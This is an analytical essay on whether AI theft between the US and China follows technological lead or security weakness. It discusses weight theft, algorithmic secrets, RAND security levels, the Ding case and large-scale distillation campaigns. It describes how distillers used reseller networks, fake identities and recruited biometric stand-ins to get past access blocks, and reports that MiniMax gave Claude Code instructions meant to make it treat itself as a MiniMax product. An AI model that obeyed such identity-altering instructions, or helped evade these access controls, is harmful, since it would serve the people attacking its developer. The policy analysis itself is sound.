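# Does AI theft run one way because of who leads or because of who is less guarded?

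## Two explanations for one-sided theft, and how to tell them apart

Theft of artificial intelligence (AI) technology means taking a developer's models, methods or other work without permission. Developers in the United States and China build most of the world's strongest AI systems, and in the known cases of theft, the technology has mostly gone from American developers to Chinese ones. *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026), testimony to a US congressional commission, describes Chinese recruitment and coercion of AI researchers, the smuggling of restricted chips, and the training of Chinese models on the outputs of American ones. Few reports describe AI technology being secretly taken out of China.

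The leader is the side whose technology is more capable at a given time, and the follower is the side trying to catch up. The gap between them is the number of months the follower would need to reach the leader's present level on its own. At parity, neither side is ahead overall, though each may be ahead in some areas. The United States leads in AI. Lohn put Chinese models about half a year behind the best American ones.

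There are two common explanations for the direction of the theft. The position explanation is that only the follower gains much from stealing. The posture explanation is that one side is more open or less well guarded than the other. If the position explanation is right, a Chinese lead would reverse the flow, and American firms or agencies would start looking for ways into Chinese laboratories. If the posture explanation is right, technology would keep leaking out of America even after America fell behind, until its developers hardened by spending money and giving up some research speed to make theft or sabotage less likely to succeed. Which explanation is right also affects who might strike, meaning damage or delay a rival's AI programme by cyber sabotage or physical attack.

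### The case for position

A leading developer gains little by stealing a model worse than its own, but a follower that steals the leader's model can skip months of work and the cost of the failed experiments the leader paid for. Banerjee gives the strongest version of this argument in *Why Steal Model Weights?*. If a laboratory has an unreleased model that makes its own AI research five times faster, a lagging country that stole the model could speed up its research by the same factor and might overtake the leader.

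Some experimental evidence suggests that being behind changes conduct. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants played a simplified race in which they could develop a technology safely or take a faster, unsafe course. Those who were behind chose the unsafe course more readily. Participants also responded to their opponent's last move, so position only partly explains their choices. The game had no option to steal, so it is at best an analogy for theft.

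William Akoto found more state-sponsored economic cyber espionage between countries with similar manufacturing strengths and technological capabilities than between dissimilar ones (American University, 2024). Distance behind the leader therefore can't be all that matters, or the least developed countries would steal the most. They likely don't because a thief has to be able to use what it takes, and because similar countries each know things the other doesn't. Whitney and Gaisford (1999) showed in *An Inquiry Into the Rationale for Economic Espionage* that two producing countries that spy on each other may both end up better off, because the spying moves technology in both directions. Before it is tested, the position explanation should be amended to predict that theft flows mainly towards a follower close enough to exploit it, with a smaller flow the other way wherever the follower is ahead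 in some part of the field.

### The case for posture

Security posture is how hard a developer is to steal from, including its cyber defence, staff vetting, secrecy and limits on access. Openness is how much a country or firm lets out by choice, through publication, public access to models, foreign hiring and free movement of staff. American AI developers look exposed on both counts. Unlike defence contractors, they let millions of strangers query their best products every day. Lohn called them "relative upstarts" with little experience of sophisticated espionage, and said their business models often depend on giving access to their technology at extreme scale.

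Staffing is another vulnerability. In *Security*, a talk by the co-lead of a task force on laboratory security, Thiergart (2025) estimated from her own dealings with the companies that an extremely high share of their technical staff are not US citizens, some of them irreplaceable. She argued that the United States should count these people as assets, and did not treat them as suspects. The laboratories cannot simply adopt the security practices of a weapons programme because, she said, American security clearances take too long for the industry, and the strict separation of projects usual in secret government work would reduce productivity too much.

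On this view, a Chinese developer steals because it can, and an American developer equally willing to steal would have fewer opportunities in China. But openness can also remove the reason to steal, because nobody needs to steal what the maker gives away. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers learned in training that make up the working system. According to Lohn, Chinese companies have taken the lead among open-weight models, and even large American firms run Chinese models on their own servers. Some technology therefore moves from China to America without counting as theft, so a tally of thefts makes the flow of technology look more one-sided than it is.

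### What a thief can take

Stealing a model's weights gives a thief the most. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the policy research organisation RAND, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights avoids that expense and needs only the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and enough chips to run it. Frontier weights are partly protected by their size, because they run to terabytes and a defender can watch for large transfers and limit the number of copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reported no publicly confirmed case of weight theft as of December 2025, though RAND counted at least one leak, and arguably two, in which a leading model of its day became permanently available outside its developer's control.

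Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for building better models, and they have no such protection. A new way to clean training data or schedule a training run may take up only a few lines of code, which a researcher can memorize and take out of the building. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), found no strong link between how valuable a method is and how easy it is to defend. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, is compact enough that someone could have learned it by overhearing a phone call. A stolen method improves every model the thief trains afterwards, whereas stolen weights provide a single model that is ready to run. But the thief needs computing power, data and engineers to use the method, and the advantage lasts only until others find it independently, which takes weeks for some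 methods and years for others.

Model outputs are the easiest of the three to reach, because developers sell them. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the outputs of another, with or without permission. It sends a strong model many thousands of questions and trains on the answers, without access to the strong model's weights. In 2026, American companies accused Chinese companies of doing this on a very large scale through fraudulent accounts.

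Whether distillation is theft is disputed. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) considers the kinds of property a distiller might be stealing and finds that none fits well. Distillation does not copy the software code that copyright might cover, and under American law a machine's output has no author unless a human contributed enough to it. Merely asking a model questions does not reproduce a patented method. Trade secret law protects information that its owner takes reasonable steps to conceal, but anyone with an account can obtain ordinary answers. That leaves a breach of the terms of service, which is not normally a crime. The best legal case concerns how a distiller gains access, since a company that uses false identities to get around a ban may violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking statute.

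Others care less about the legal category than about the result. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued that distillation bypasses the defences built to protect model weights, saves Chinese developers scarce computing power and keeps them in place as "an even faster follower" (CNAS, 2026). An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, calls the practice industrial-scale theft. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) recounts that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, also used the word "theft" when he threatened Chinese laboratories with sanctions in July 2026. Lohn regards distillation as a growing threat but told the commission that it was uncertain whether the anti-hacking, copyright or economic espionage statutes prohibit it.

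Sokhansanj's legal argument is stronger under current law. For explaining the direction of copying, though, the legal label matters less than the fact that one developer obtained something another had tried to withhold. "Unauthorised copying" describes this without settling the legal question. Distillation also fits both explanations. It depends on public access, which reflects how guarded a developer is, and it is most useful when the model that answers is stronger than the model that learns, which reflects who leads.

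The chance that any of these routes works depends on the defences. RAND described five security levels, each defined by the attacker it should stop. Level 1 (SL1) stops amateurs, and SL2 stops most professionals making opportunistic, low-effort attempts. SL3 stops criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders. SL4 stops most routine operations by the leading state hacking groups, and SL5 could plausibly stop most of the few operations that the most capable states give top priority. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve with existing tools. Thiergart guessed in May 2025 that most frontier laboratories were somewhere between finishing SL2 and reaching SL3, with some well below that. By May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) had published a first version of a specification for SL5, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew up a parallel scale for algorithmic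 secrets. Its upper levels call for shielded buildings, limits on travel and possibly living quarters on site.

### When theft pays

A simple rule shows how position and posture fit together. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and no government or company is known to use it. A developer or state steals if

p × v × (months saved) > c

where p is the chance that the theft succeeds, v is the value of one month of progress to the thief, and c is the cost of the attempt, including any retaliation. The months saved are

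max(0, gap − delivery time) + k

Delivery time is how long the thief needs to get the material out and put it to use. A thief that is seven months behind and needs three months to get a stolen model running gains four months. If delivery takes longer than the gap, the thief would reach the same point sooner through its own work, so that part of the sum is zero. The term k is the number of months of work the thief would save by learning what the other side knows and it does not. A leader can have a positive k too, since a follower may have found a trick that the leader missed.

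Published models have a similar structure. In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), actors compare the value of an AI capability with the cost of acquiring it, and more of them want it as that cost falls. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) describes a defender who commits to a level of protection and an attacker who sees it and then decides how hard to try. The attacker gains more the longer a break-in remains usable but must spend effort searching, so a defender who finds and repairs flaws quickly can make a technically possible attack not worth attempting.

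A follower with a gap of 7 months, a delivery time of 3 months and a k of 1 month saves 7 − 3 + 1 = 5 months through theft. In this example, each month is worth $1 billion and the attempt costs $0.5 billion. The table gives the payoff for this case and two variations of it.

| Case | Chance of success (p) | Gap | Months saved | Expected gain | Payoff after cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.6 | 7 months | 5 | $3.0 billion | $2.5 billion |
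| Leader improves its security | 0.2 | 7 months | 5 | $1.0 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Follower narrows the gap | 0.6 | 4 months | 2 | $1.2 billion | $0.7 billion |

Better security removes four-fifths of the payoff, and a narrower gap removes nearly as much. Someone who saw only that theft had become less attractive could not tell which change was responsible. Both explanations work through the same rule, in which security posture mainly affects p and position in the race affects the months saved.

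The months at stake and the chance of success also interact, because the rule multiplies them. To make theft not worthwhile, the leader must push the chance of success below 0.1 when 5 months are at stake, but only below 0.25 when 2 months are. So a developer far ahead of its rivals needs better security than one slightly ahead to be equally safe.

The value of a month, v, differs greatly from thief to thief. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that whoever steals a model still has to pay to run it, and that running a model at the scale of today's leading ones could cost far more than training it did. A thief short of chips therefore gains less from each month it saves. If v in the starting case were $0.2 billion instead of $1 billion, the payoff would drop from $2.5 billion to $0.1 billion, even if the gap and the leader's security stayed the same. A less skilled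 thief also gains less, especially from algorithmic secrets. This is probably why poor countries with strong reasons to catch up do not account for most recorded AI theft.

The cost c is the hardest term to estimate, since most of it depends on what the victim does after the theft. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 experts and officials, who rated a national strategy to deter foreign states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as the most important measure. In the rule, deterrence works by raising c. A theft may also remove the chance of later ones. Banerjee suggests that a state might get only one chance before the laboratories tighten their defences, but adds that he would not be surprised if it got many, because security is hard.

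### Cases that can separate the explanations

The present American and Chinese record fits both explanations equally well, because the United States is both ahead in AI and the more open society. A Chinese developer that considers stealing could save many months and has a fair chance of success (p), while an American developer would save fewer months and probably has a lower p. More cases of the same kind, however well documented, would not help to tell the two explanations apart.

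Some of the imbalance may also come from uneven reporting. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. Thefts become known when victims, prosecutors or journalists disclose them, and such disclosures are more common in an open society. If American agencies had broken into Chinese AI laboratories, neither government would have much reason to announce it.

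Better evidence has to come from cases in which the leader is not also the more open one, such as copying within a single country. Two American laboratories are subject to the same laws, hire from the same pool of people and sell access in much the same way, yet one may be months ahead of the other. The same is true of two Chinese laboratories. If position drives copying, the laggard should copy from the front-runner in both countries, even when the two firms are about equally well guarded. If posture drives it, copying between equally guarded firms should have no regular direction, and where security differs, the better-guarded firm should copy from the less guarded one, whichever is ahead. The comparison is imperfect because a domestic rival can sue, while a foreign one often cannot do so effectively, so c differs from the international case.

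A second comparison keeps the two countries and reverses the lead. China is ahead in batteries and rare earth processing, while the general openness of each society is roughly the same as in the AI case. If the position explanation is right, American and other foreign firms will go after Chinese know-how in these industries, and Beijing will try to keep it from leaving. If the posture explanation is right, technology will continue to leak mainly from the American side, and little will leave China. Counting only successful thefts could mislead, because p might be so low in a well-guarded Chinese industry that American firms with a great deal to gain never make an attempt. Attempts to license Chinese technology or hire Chinese engineers, and new Chinese restrictions on either, are better signs of which side wants the other's technology.

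The third comparison is historical and looks at a lead that changes hands, as the industrial lead passed from Britain to the United States. If position determines who copies whom, the direction of copying should reverse some time after the lead does, and the country that used to copy should start to defend the kind of property it used to ignore. If posture determines it, the direction should change only when one side becomes more closed or the other more open, regardless of what has happened to the lead.

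Espionage by a leader against a follower is harder to interpret. In its crude form, the position explanation gives the leader no reason to spy, though the rule allows for it through k. States also spy for reasons unrelated to catching up, so what the intruder was looking for is better evidence than the intrusion itself. Where good records survive of what a follower took and what it gained, we can test the size of the gains as well as the direction of the theft. If the position explanation is right, the gains should be larger where the gap is wider, provided the follower could use what it stole.

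All of these comparisons assume that how guarded a country is doesn't depend on whether it leads, but it may. A country at the frontier is open partly because its lead attracts foreign researchers and paying customers. A follower may give its models away to win users, which Lohn takes to be the Chinese aim, and may lose interest in doing so once it is ahead. RAND found that the higher security levels considerably reduce productivity and convenience, so a laboratory with a rival close behind has reason to delay adopting them. *Eavesdropping and Innovation* (Chen, Jungbauer and Lemus, 2022) models one firm that experiments while another spies on it, and each firm's effort depends on the other's. A larger prize keeps the innovator at work longer, which makes spying more worthwhile, and more spying leads the innovator to give up sooner. Stronger patents can therefore reduce innovation.

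If leaders tighten security because they lead, the pattern of thefts can mislead. In the table, stealing from the well-guarded leader with a 7-month advantage is worth $0.5 billion to a thief, while stealing from the poorly guarded one with a 4-month advantage is worth $0.7 billion. Someone comparing the two might conclude that position did not matter, because theft is more attractive against the side with the smaller lead, even though the larger lead was the reason for the better security. The order of events can help somewhat in telling the explanations apart. If posture follows position, a country that takes the lead should begin to restrict what it used to publish or sell, and one that falls behind should relax. If posture is a lasting national habit, neither side should change its conduct much when the lead changes.

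## What has flowed between American and Chinese AI developers

During 2026 American companies and officials accused Chinese AI developers mainly of distillation, which means training their models on American models' answers. In the best-documented theft of internal secrets, an older case, Google engineer Linwei Ding copied thousands of pages about the company's computing systems. Technology has also moved from China to the United States, mostly as models that Chinese developers published for anyone to download.

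### The distillation accusations of 2026

OpenAI wrote to the China committee of the US House of Representatives on 12 February. In excerpts published by The News, a Pakistani newspaper, OpenAI said it had seen accounts associated with employees of DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, use third-party services to disguise where their requests came from. It also said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs of American models automatically. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that OpenAI had begun raising the matter privately soon after DeepSeek released R1, the cheap reasoning model that made the company famous in early 2025. DeepSeek did not immediately reply to reporters.

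Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main abilities sought | What tied the accounts to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
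| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use | Technical records of the requests, and timing that matched its product plans |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Request records that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies | Request records that led to specific researchers |

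Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the extraction requests with those of unrelated customers. Some prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, which yields examples of how to solve a problem as well as the solution. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, which can help train another model. Anthropic said it was highly confident in its attributions and that industry partners had corroborated some of them. It did not publish the underlying logs, so outsiders cannot check its findings.

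On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote to the heads of government agencies that foreign entities, mostly in China, were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to extract capabilities from American models. Defense One (2026) noted that he named no companies. PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander". In July, Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable, then Anthropic's strongest publicly available model, to develop its own Kimi K3 (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026).

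The most detailed accusation came in September, when the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had accused. They wrote that the six had extracted billions of tokens, the short chunks of text that language models process, from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers, and their systems switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one. MiniMax also gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, instructions meant to make it treat itself as a MiniMax product.

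The agencies wrote only that the Chinese government was likely aware of the activity. The Next Web, in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, pointed out that this does not mean the government directed it, and found the caution notable in a document so specific about technique.

Some details in the advisory are hard to reconcile with what is known about the models. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and an earlier model, V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, while OpenAI released GPT-5 that August and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant later updates of DeepSeek's models, but the period they gave would still be wrong. Their list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI gives away, so Moonshot needed no false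 account to use it. These problems don't undo the central accusation, which agrees with what OpenAI and Anthropic had already reported. But that agreement is weaker support if the agencies got much of their data from the same companies.

None of the six companies answered The Next Web's questions, and a Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the advisory as an attack on China's development. The fullest official reply had come on 27 July, after American officials threatened sanctions over Kimi K3. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce said that the accusations lacked evidence and legal backing, and were a double standard because many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The statement's translators at Georgetown University remarked that the ministry denied the practice while calling it widespread in both countries.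 A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai treats the distillation charge as the start of a new round of technology controls, driven by American unease about Chinese open models.

The complaint of a double standard has some force outside China too. CyberScoop noted in *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* that American developers face lawsuits from authors, artists and media organisations who say the companies trained on their work illegally. Those lawsuits bear on who is entitled to complain, but not on whether the Chinese companies did what OpenAI and Anthropic described. The Chinese companies have said little publicly about those accusations.

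### The Ding case

Ding's case is better evidence than the distillation disclosures in one respect, because a court has examined it. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The documents described the hardware and software behind large AI models, including the design of Google's AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and a network card that moves data around it.

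While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another as its chief executive. He told potential investors that he could copy Google's technology, adapt it and build a supercomputer for AI. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned within two weeks.

A federal jury in San Francisco convicted him in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The espionage charges required proof that he intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. Prosecutors pointed to his application to a government talent programme in Shanghai, in which he wrote that he planned to help China reach the international level in computing power. They also presented evidence that he intended to help two entities that the Chinese government controlled.

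Judge Vince Chhabria found the evidence of espionage insufficient. On 20 August, he threw out all seven espionage counts against former Google engineer Ding and upheld the seven for theft, as Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Ding's lawyers had argued that the government proved none of the charges, and he is appealing the remaining convictions, as MLex noted in *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

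The US government still imposed sanctions in October on Ding's company, the Chinese investment firm MiraclePlus and three partnerships connected to it, as VOA reported in *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The sanctions law applies to anyone who engages in or benefits from significant theft of American trade secrets, and does not require an espionage conviction.

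The courts have established that an engineer stole secrets to start a business, but not that he did so for the Chinese state. Although his claims to investors show what he hoped to gain from the documents, they are not evidence that anyone in China built a working system from them. The documents were also valuable outside China. Reuters reported that some of the chip designs were meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft.

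### From China to the United States

American companies have openly adopted Chinese AI models. The main attraction is cost, according to TechRadar's *The great AI Irony*. DeepSeek's models are far cheaper than their rivals, and a business can run them on hardware it already owns without paying for a licence.

The Chinese commerce ministry cited an appeal from nearly 200 American start-ups urging Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open models. It said some large American multinationals also thought companies should be allowed to use these models.

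Thinking Machines, an American laboratory, reportedly used outputs of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in training its own model, Inkling. That would be distillation too, but Moonshot publishes the model's weights, so an American developer can run it on its own machines and collect as many answers as it likes. The commerce ministry claimed that many American companies do this, but did not name them.

Under the rule in the previous section, an American laboratory that is already ahead has no gap to close and could gain only k, the saving from what the Chinese side alone knows. When a Chinese developer releases a model's weights and describes its methods in a technical paper, the laboratory can get much of k by downloading them. Theft would add only what the developer held back, such as its training data, records of failed experiments and unreleased models, which may not be worth the risk of being caught.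 The lack of known American thefts is therefore no evidence that Americans don't want Chinese AI technology, because their behavior would look much the same from outside whether they wanted a great deal of it or none.

The start-ups' appeal shows demand from customers, such as businesses that run DeepSeek's model to save money. It doesn't show whether OpenAI or Anthropic would like to see a Chinese rival's training methods, and only a laboratory's interest in those methods would resemble what the Chinese companies allegedly wanted from Claude. There is little evidence on whether American laboratories have that interest beyond the report about Thinking Machines and the ministry's unspecific claim.

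This public record leaves out secret government operations, including American ones. The public learned that the NSA had broken into Huawei's systems only because someone leaked documents about it, so the absence of reports about similar operations against Chinese AI laboratories is only weak evidence that there were none.

### How much distillation explains Chinese progress

The three American agencies made the strongest claim, saying that distillation was the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy and made their development much faster and cheaper. They considered DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading because it left out the cost of the data that DeepSeek extracted. DeepSeek's technical report had warned that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments, so it was always a poor measure of what the model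 cost to develop.

Other American accounts are more moderate. Anthropic wrote that the Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Just Security argued that engineering alone does not account for China's efficiency gains, which leaves room for it to explain some of them. Kratsios conceded in his April memo, quoted by Asia Times, that models built by unauthorised distillation do not match the full performance of the original. The Chinese commerce ministry instead attributes China's progress to years of basic research. It pointed to the very short interval between American and Chinese releases, and to areas such as front-end coding, the programming of what users see on a screen, where it considers Chinese progress especially strong.

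Anthropic made Fable 5 generally available on 9 June 2026, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 37 days later, on 16 July. That is too little time to build a very large model from scratch, so most of the work on K3 must have come before Moonshot could query Fable. But it is enough time to collect a few million answers and use them to refine a nearly finished model. Collection can also start quickly. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The ministry's point is therefore evidence against Moonshot having copied K3 wholesale from Fable, but not against a contribution from Fable in the last stage of training, or from the older American models that, according to the agencies, Moonshot had been distilling since mid-2025.

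The reported volumes don't settle the matter either. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even several billion tokens of output from American models would be a tiny fraction of the total. But a worked solution to a hard problem teaches a model far more than the same amount of ordinary web text, and developers use such examples late in training, when a small amount of data can change a model's abilities a lot. DeepSeek accounted for only about 1% of the exchanges that Anthropic counted, which could mean that it relied little on Claude, needed few examples, or got most of its data from OpenAI.

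If a Chinese model outperformed American ones in some area, that would be better evidence of independent work, since a model trained to imitate another should rarely surpass it. But a model trained to imitate several others can end up better overall than any one of them, and the agencies say that the Chinese companies try to extract the best features of each American model.

Both sides have reasons to exaggerate. Anthropic supports export controls on advanced chips and used its disclosure to argue for them. It argued that Chinese progress does not show the controls have failed if that progress comes partly from distillation, and that the controls also limit distillation because extraction on this scale requires chips. The Chinese ministry was trying to prevent sanctions. Comparing the same Chinese model trained with and without American outputs would settle the question, but only the Chinese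 developers can do this. On the present evidence, distillation probably saved them considerable time and money in the later stages of training, but query counts cannot establish the agencies' claim that it is the core of what they do.

Lohn's half-year estimate of the American lead measures the gap between existing models, which already reflect whatever Chinese developers gained from American outputs. If much of the Chinese models' performance came from distillation, catching up unaided would take longer than six months, and a Chinese developer has more to gain from copying than the published comparisons suggest.

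### American exposure

The explanation that American developers are less guarded fits a good part of this record. American laboratories sell answers from their best public models to anyone with an account, and their attempts to exclude Chinese users have not worked well. Lawfare describes a supply chain for evading these restrictions. Intermediaries supply foreign phone numbers and payment services, and generate fake identity documents. When a laboratory requires a live biometric check, agents travel to low-income countries and recruit people to pass it. In research cited by TechRadar, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab found resellers of access to Claude operating openly on the shopping site Taobao, on GitHub and on Telegram.

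Generosity created some of the weak points. Anthropic found that distillers most often set up fraudulent accounts through its programmes for education, security research and start-ups, and it has since tightened verification for all three. A more secretive company would not have had such programmes to exploit.

People also carry knowledge across the border, usually lawfully. Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, earned his doctorate in Pittsburgh (Fortune, 2026). American universities and companies train many of the engineers who later compete with them. The same openness allowed Ding, a Chinese national, to work at Google with access to its chip designs. An American who wanted to steal from a Chinese laboratory this way would first have to be hired there, and Chinese laboratories employ far fewer foreigners.

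Ding's methods were also not very sophisticated. He moved the files into a Google account in his own name, and could still download them nineteen months after the first uploads. The judge considered him a feeble thief, yet he managed this at Google, which has been defending itself against state hackers for much longer than OpenAI or Anthropic has existed. That makes it easy to believe Thiergart's guess that most frontier laboratories fall short of the security level meant to stop disloyal insiders.

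However, public access supports the posture explanation less than it first seems to. Chinese developers are at least as open with their products as American ones, since they release the weights of many of their models. If open access alone determined who gets copied, copying would run towards the United States at least as strongly as towards China. Some copying may run that way, but it doesn't appear in a count of thefts, whereas distillation of Claude counts as unauthorised because Anthropic forbids it and blocks Chinese users. In this sense, American laboratories are the more closed side on product access, but they guard something valuable badly. Posture explains more of the Ding case, because the two countries differ in whom they admit to their workplaces.

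### Chinese demand

The evidence that AI theft runs one way because of who leads comes mostly from what the Chinese companies chose to take. Anthropic found that each of the three campaigns targeted the abilities that most set Claude apart from other models. MiniMax switched to a newly released model within a day, as one would expect of a developer trying to catch up. The switch is hard to explain by weak protection alone, since the older model was just as accessible as before. The American agencies also explained the distillation as an attempt to close the gap between Chinese and American models. Ding's application to the Shanghai programme likewise described a plan to bring China up to a level that others had already reached.

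Chinese demand for American models also continued as access became harder. American companies added geographic blocks, phone verification and biometric checks, and Chinese users paid resellers to get around them. Yusuf Mahmood told a House committee in April 2026 that all major American AI companies, including Google and xAI, had accused Chinese companies of distillation. A developer would not keep paying intermediaries and replacing banned accounts across so many providers if it expected little from American outputs.

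Not all of this demand comes from being behind, though. The agencies' lists include small, cheap models such as GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 alongside the strongest ones. A developer that wants large amounts of passable training data may prefer a cheap model to a stronger one, even if that developer is in the lead. MiniMax used Claude Code to write and check its own software, as paying customers in other countries do. DeepSeek's use of Claude to produce politically safe answers saved its staff some work but did not bring it closer to the American frontier. These kinds of demand would continue if Chinese developers caught up, and perhaps even if they took the lead.

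### What the case can decide

The American and Chinese record rules out the simplest forms of both explanations. Chinese developers paid to get past barriers and pursued the newest models, so American carelessness alone does not explain what they obtained. The side that is ahead also finds the other side's technology useful, since American companies are openly adopting it.

The record is not enough to tell how much of the one-way theft would remain if the United States lost its lead but stayed as open as it is, or kept its lead but became more guarded. No Chinese laboratory has yet been clearly ahead while keeping its work secret, so it is unknown how American developers would respond to one. The Ding case suggests looking at Google's American rivals too, since they could have used the same chip designs.

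## Copying between AI developers in the same country

National openness can't explain the direction of copying between two firms in the same country. Three such cases are public in enough detail to examine. Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had partly used OpenAI's models to train its own. xAI accused OpenAI of taking its secrets. A group calling itself HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had built a model from one of Alibaba's.

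### Musk's testimony about OpenAI's models

Musk testified on 30 April 2026 in his lawsuit against OpenAI over its change from a non-profit to a for-profit company. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked him whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's models. According to WIRED's *Elon Musk Seemingly Admits xAI Has Used OpenAI’s Models to Train Its Own*, Musk replied that AI companies generally do this, and when Savitt asked whether that meant yes, he said "Partly." TechRound, citing the New York Times, also reports the admission in slightly different words, quoting the first answer as "Generally A.I. companies distill other A.I. companies."

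Savitt then asked whether xAI had used OpenAI's technology in any way. Musk answered that it was standard practice to use other AIs to "validate" one's own. Checking a model's answers against a rival's is a more limited use than training on the rival's answers, so this remark makes it harder to tell how much xAI took. In the reported exchange, Musk didn't say which models xAI had used, when, or how many answers it had collected.

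Musk's testimony is strong evidence that some distillation took place, because he was under oath and the admission was awkward for his company. His claim about other companies is weaker evidence, since it made xAI's conduct look normal. However, *Elon Musk testifies that xAI trained Grok on OpenAI models*, a TechCrunch report, noted that tech workers already widely assumed American laboratories distilled one another's models to avoid falling behind.

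xAI was the follower when it started. Musk launched it in July 2023, eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Two years later, xAI's own court filings still credited OpenAI with over 80% of the chatbot market, according to PPC Land, although market share measures customers rather than capability. The two firms' products were about equally accessible, since both sold answers to the public. OpenAI could have questioned xAI's Grok models as easily as xAI could question OpenAI's. The copying that Musk admitted therefore fits the position explanation better than the posture explanation, unless OpenAI was also training on Grok's answers, and there is little public evidence on that.

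Copying between developers in the same country rarely appears in accounts of AI theft. An American company can usually buy access to an American model under its own name, whereas Chinese companies had to get around a ban. Fedasiuk wants Washington to punish the fraud used to get around it, rather than distillation itself. In a joint letter that CEPA, a policy institute, described in 2026, more than 20 American technology companies similarly asked policymakers not to confuse distillation with unlawful misappropriation. OpenAI later signed the letter too. Two followers can therefore use a leader's answers in much the same way, but only the one the leader has barred needs false accounts. The record between America and China is one-way partly because Chinese companies aren't allowed to be customers.

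### xAI's suit against OpenAI

xAI has also accused OpenAI of benefiting from theft in the opposite direction. In August 2025 it sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, who had quit three days after selling about $7 million of company stock. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), xAI said Li had admitted in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, that he took secrets about Grok and tried to cover his tracks. Li has since denied wrongdoing.

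xAI sued OpenAI itself in September. It alleged that Li had uploaded its source code to a personal cloud account the day after an OpenAI recruiter sent him a link to a cloud storage location. In OpenAI's *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025), its lawyers answered that the link led to paperwork about pay and benefits. Li never joined OpenAI. Another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, did join, and xAI alleged that he had copied source code to his own device before leaving. But by xAI's account he deleted it before he started his new job. The lawyers pointed out that xAI had not alleged that either man transferred the code to OpenAI.

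Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's trade secrets suit against OpenAI in February 2026. She wrote that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI around the same time but not to any misconduct by OpenAI, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). She refused xAI's request for six months to investigate further, saying the company should have looked into the facts before suing.

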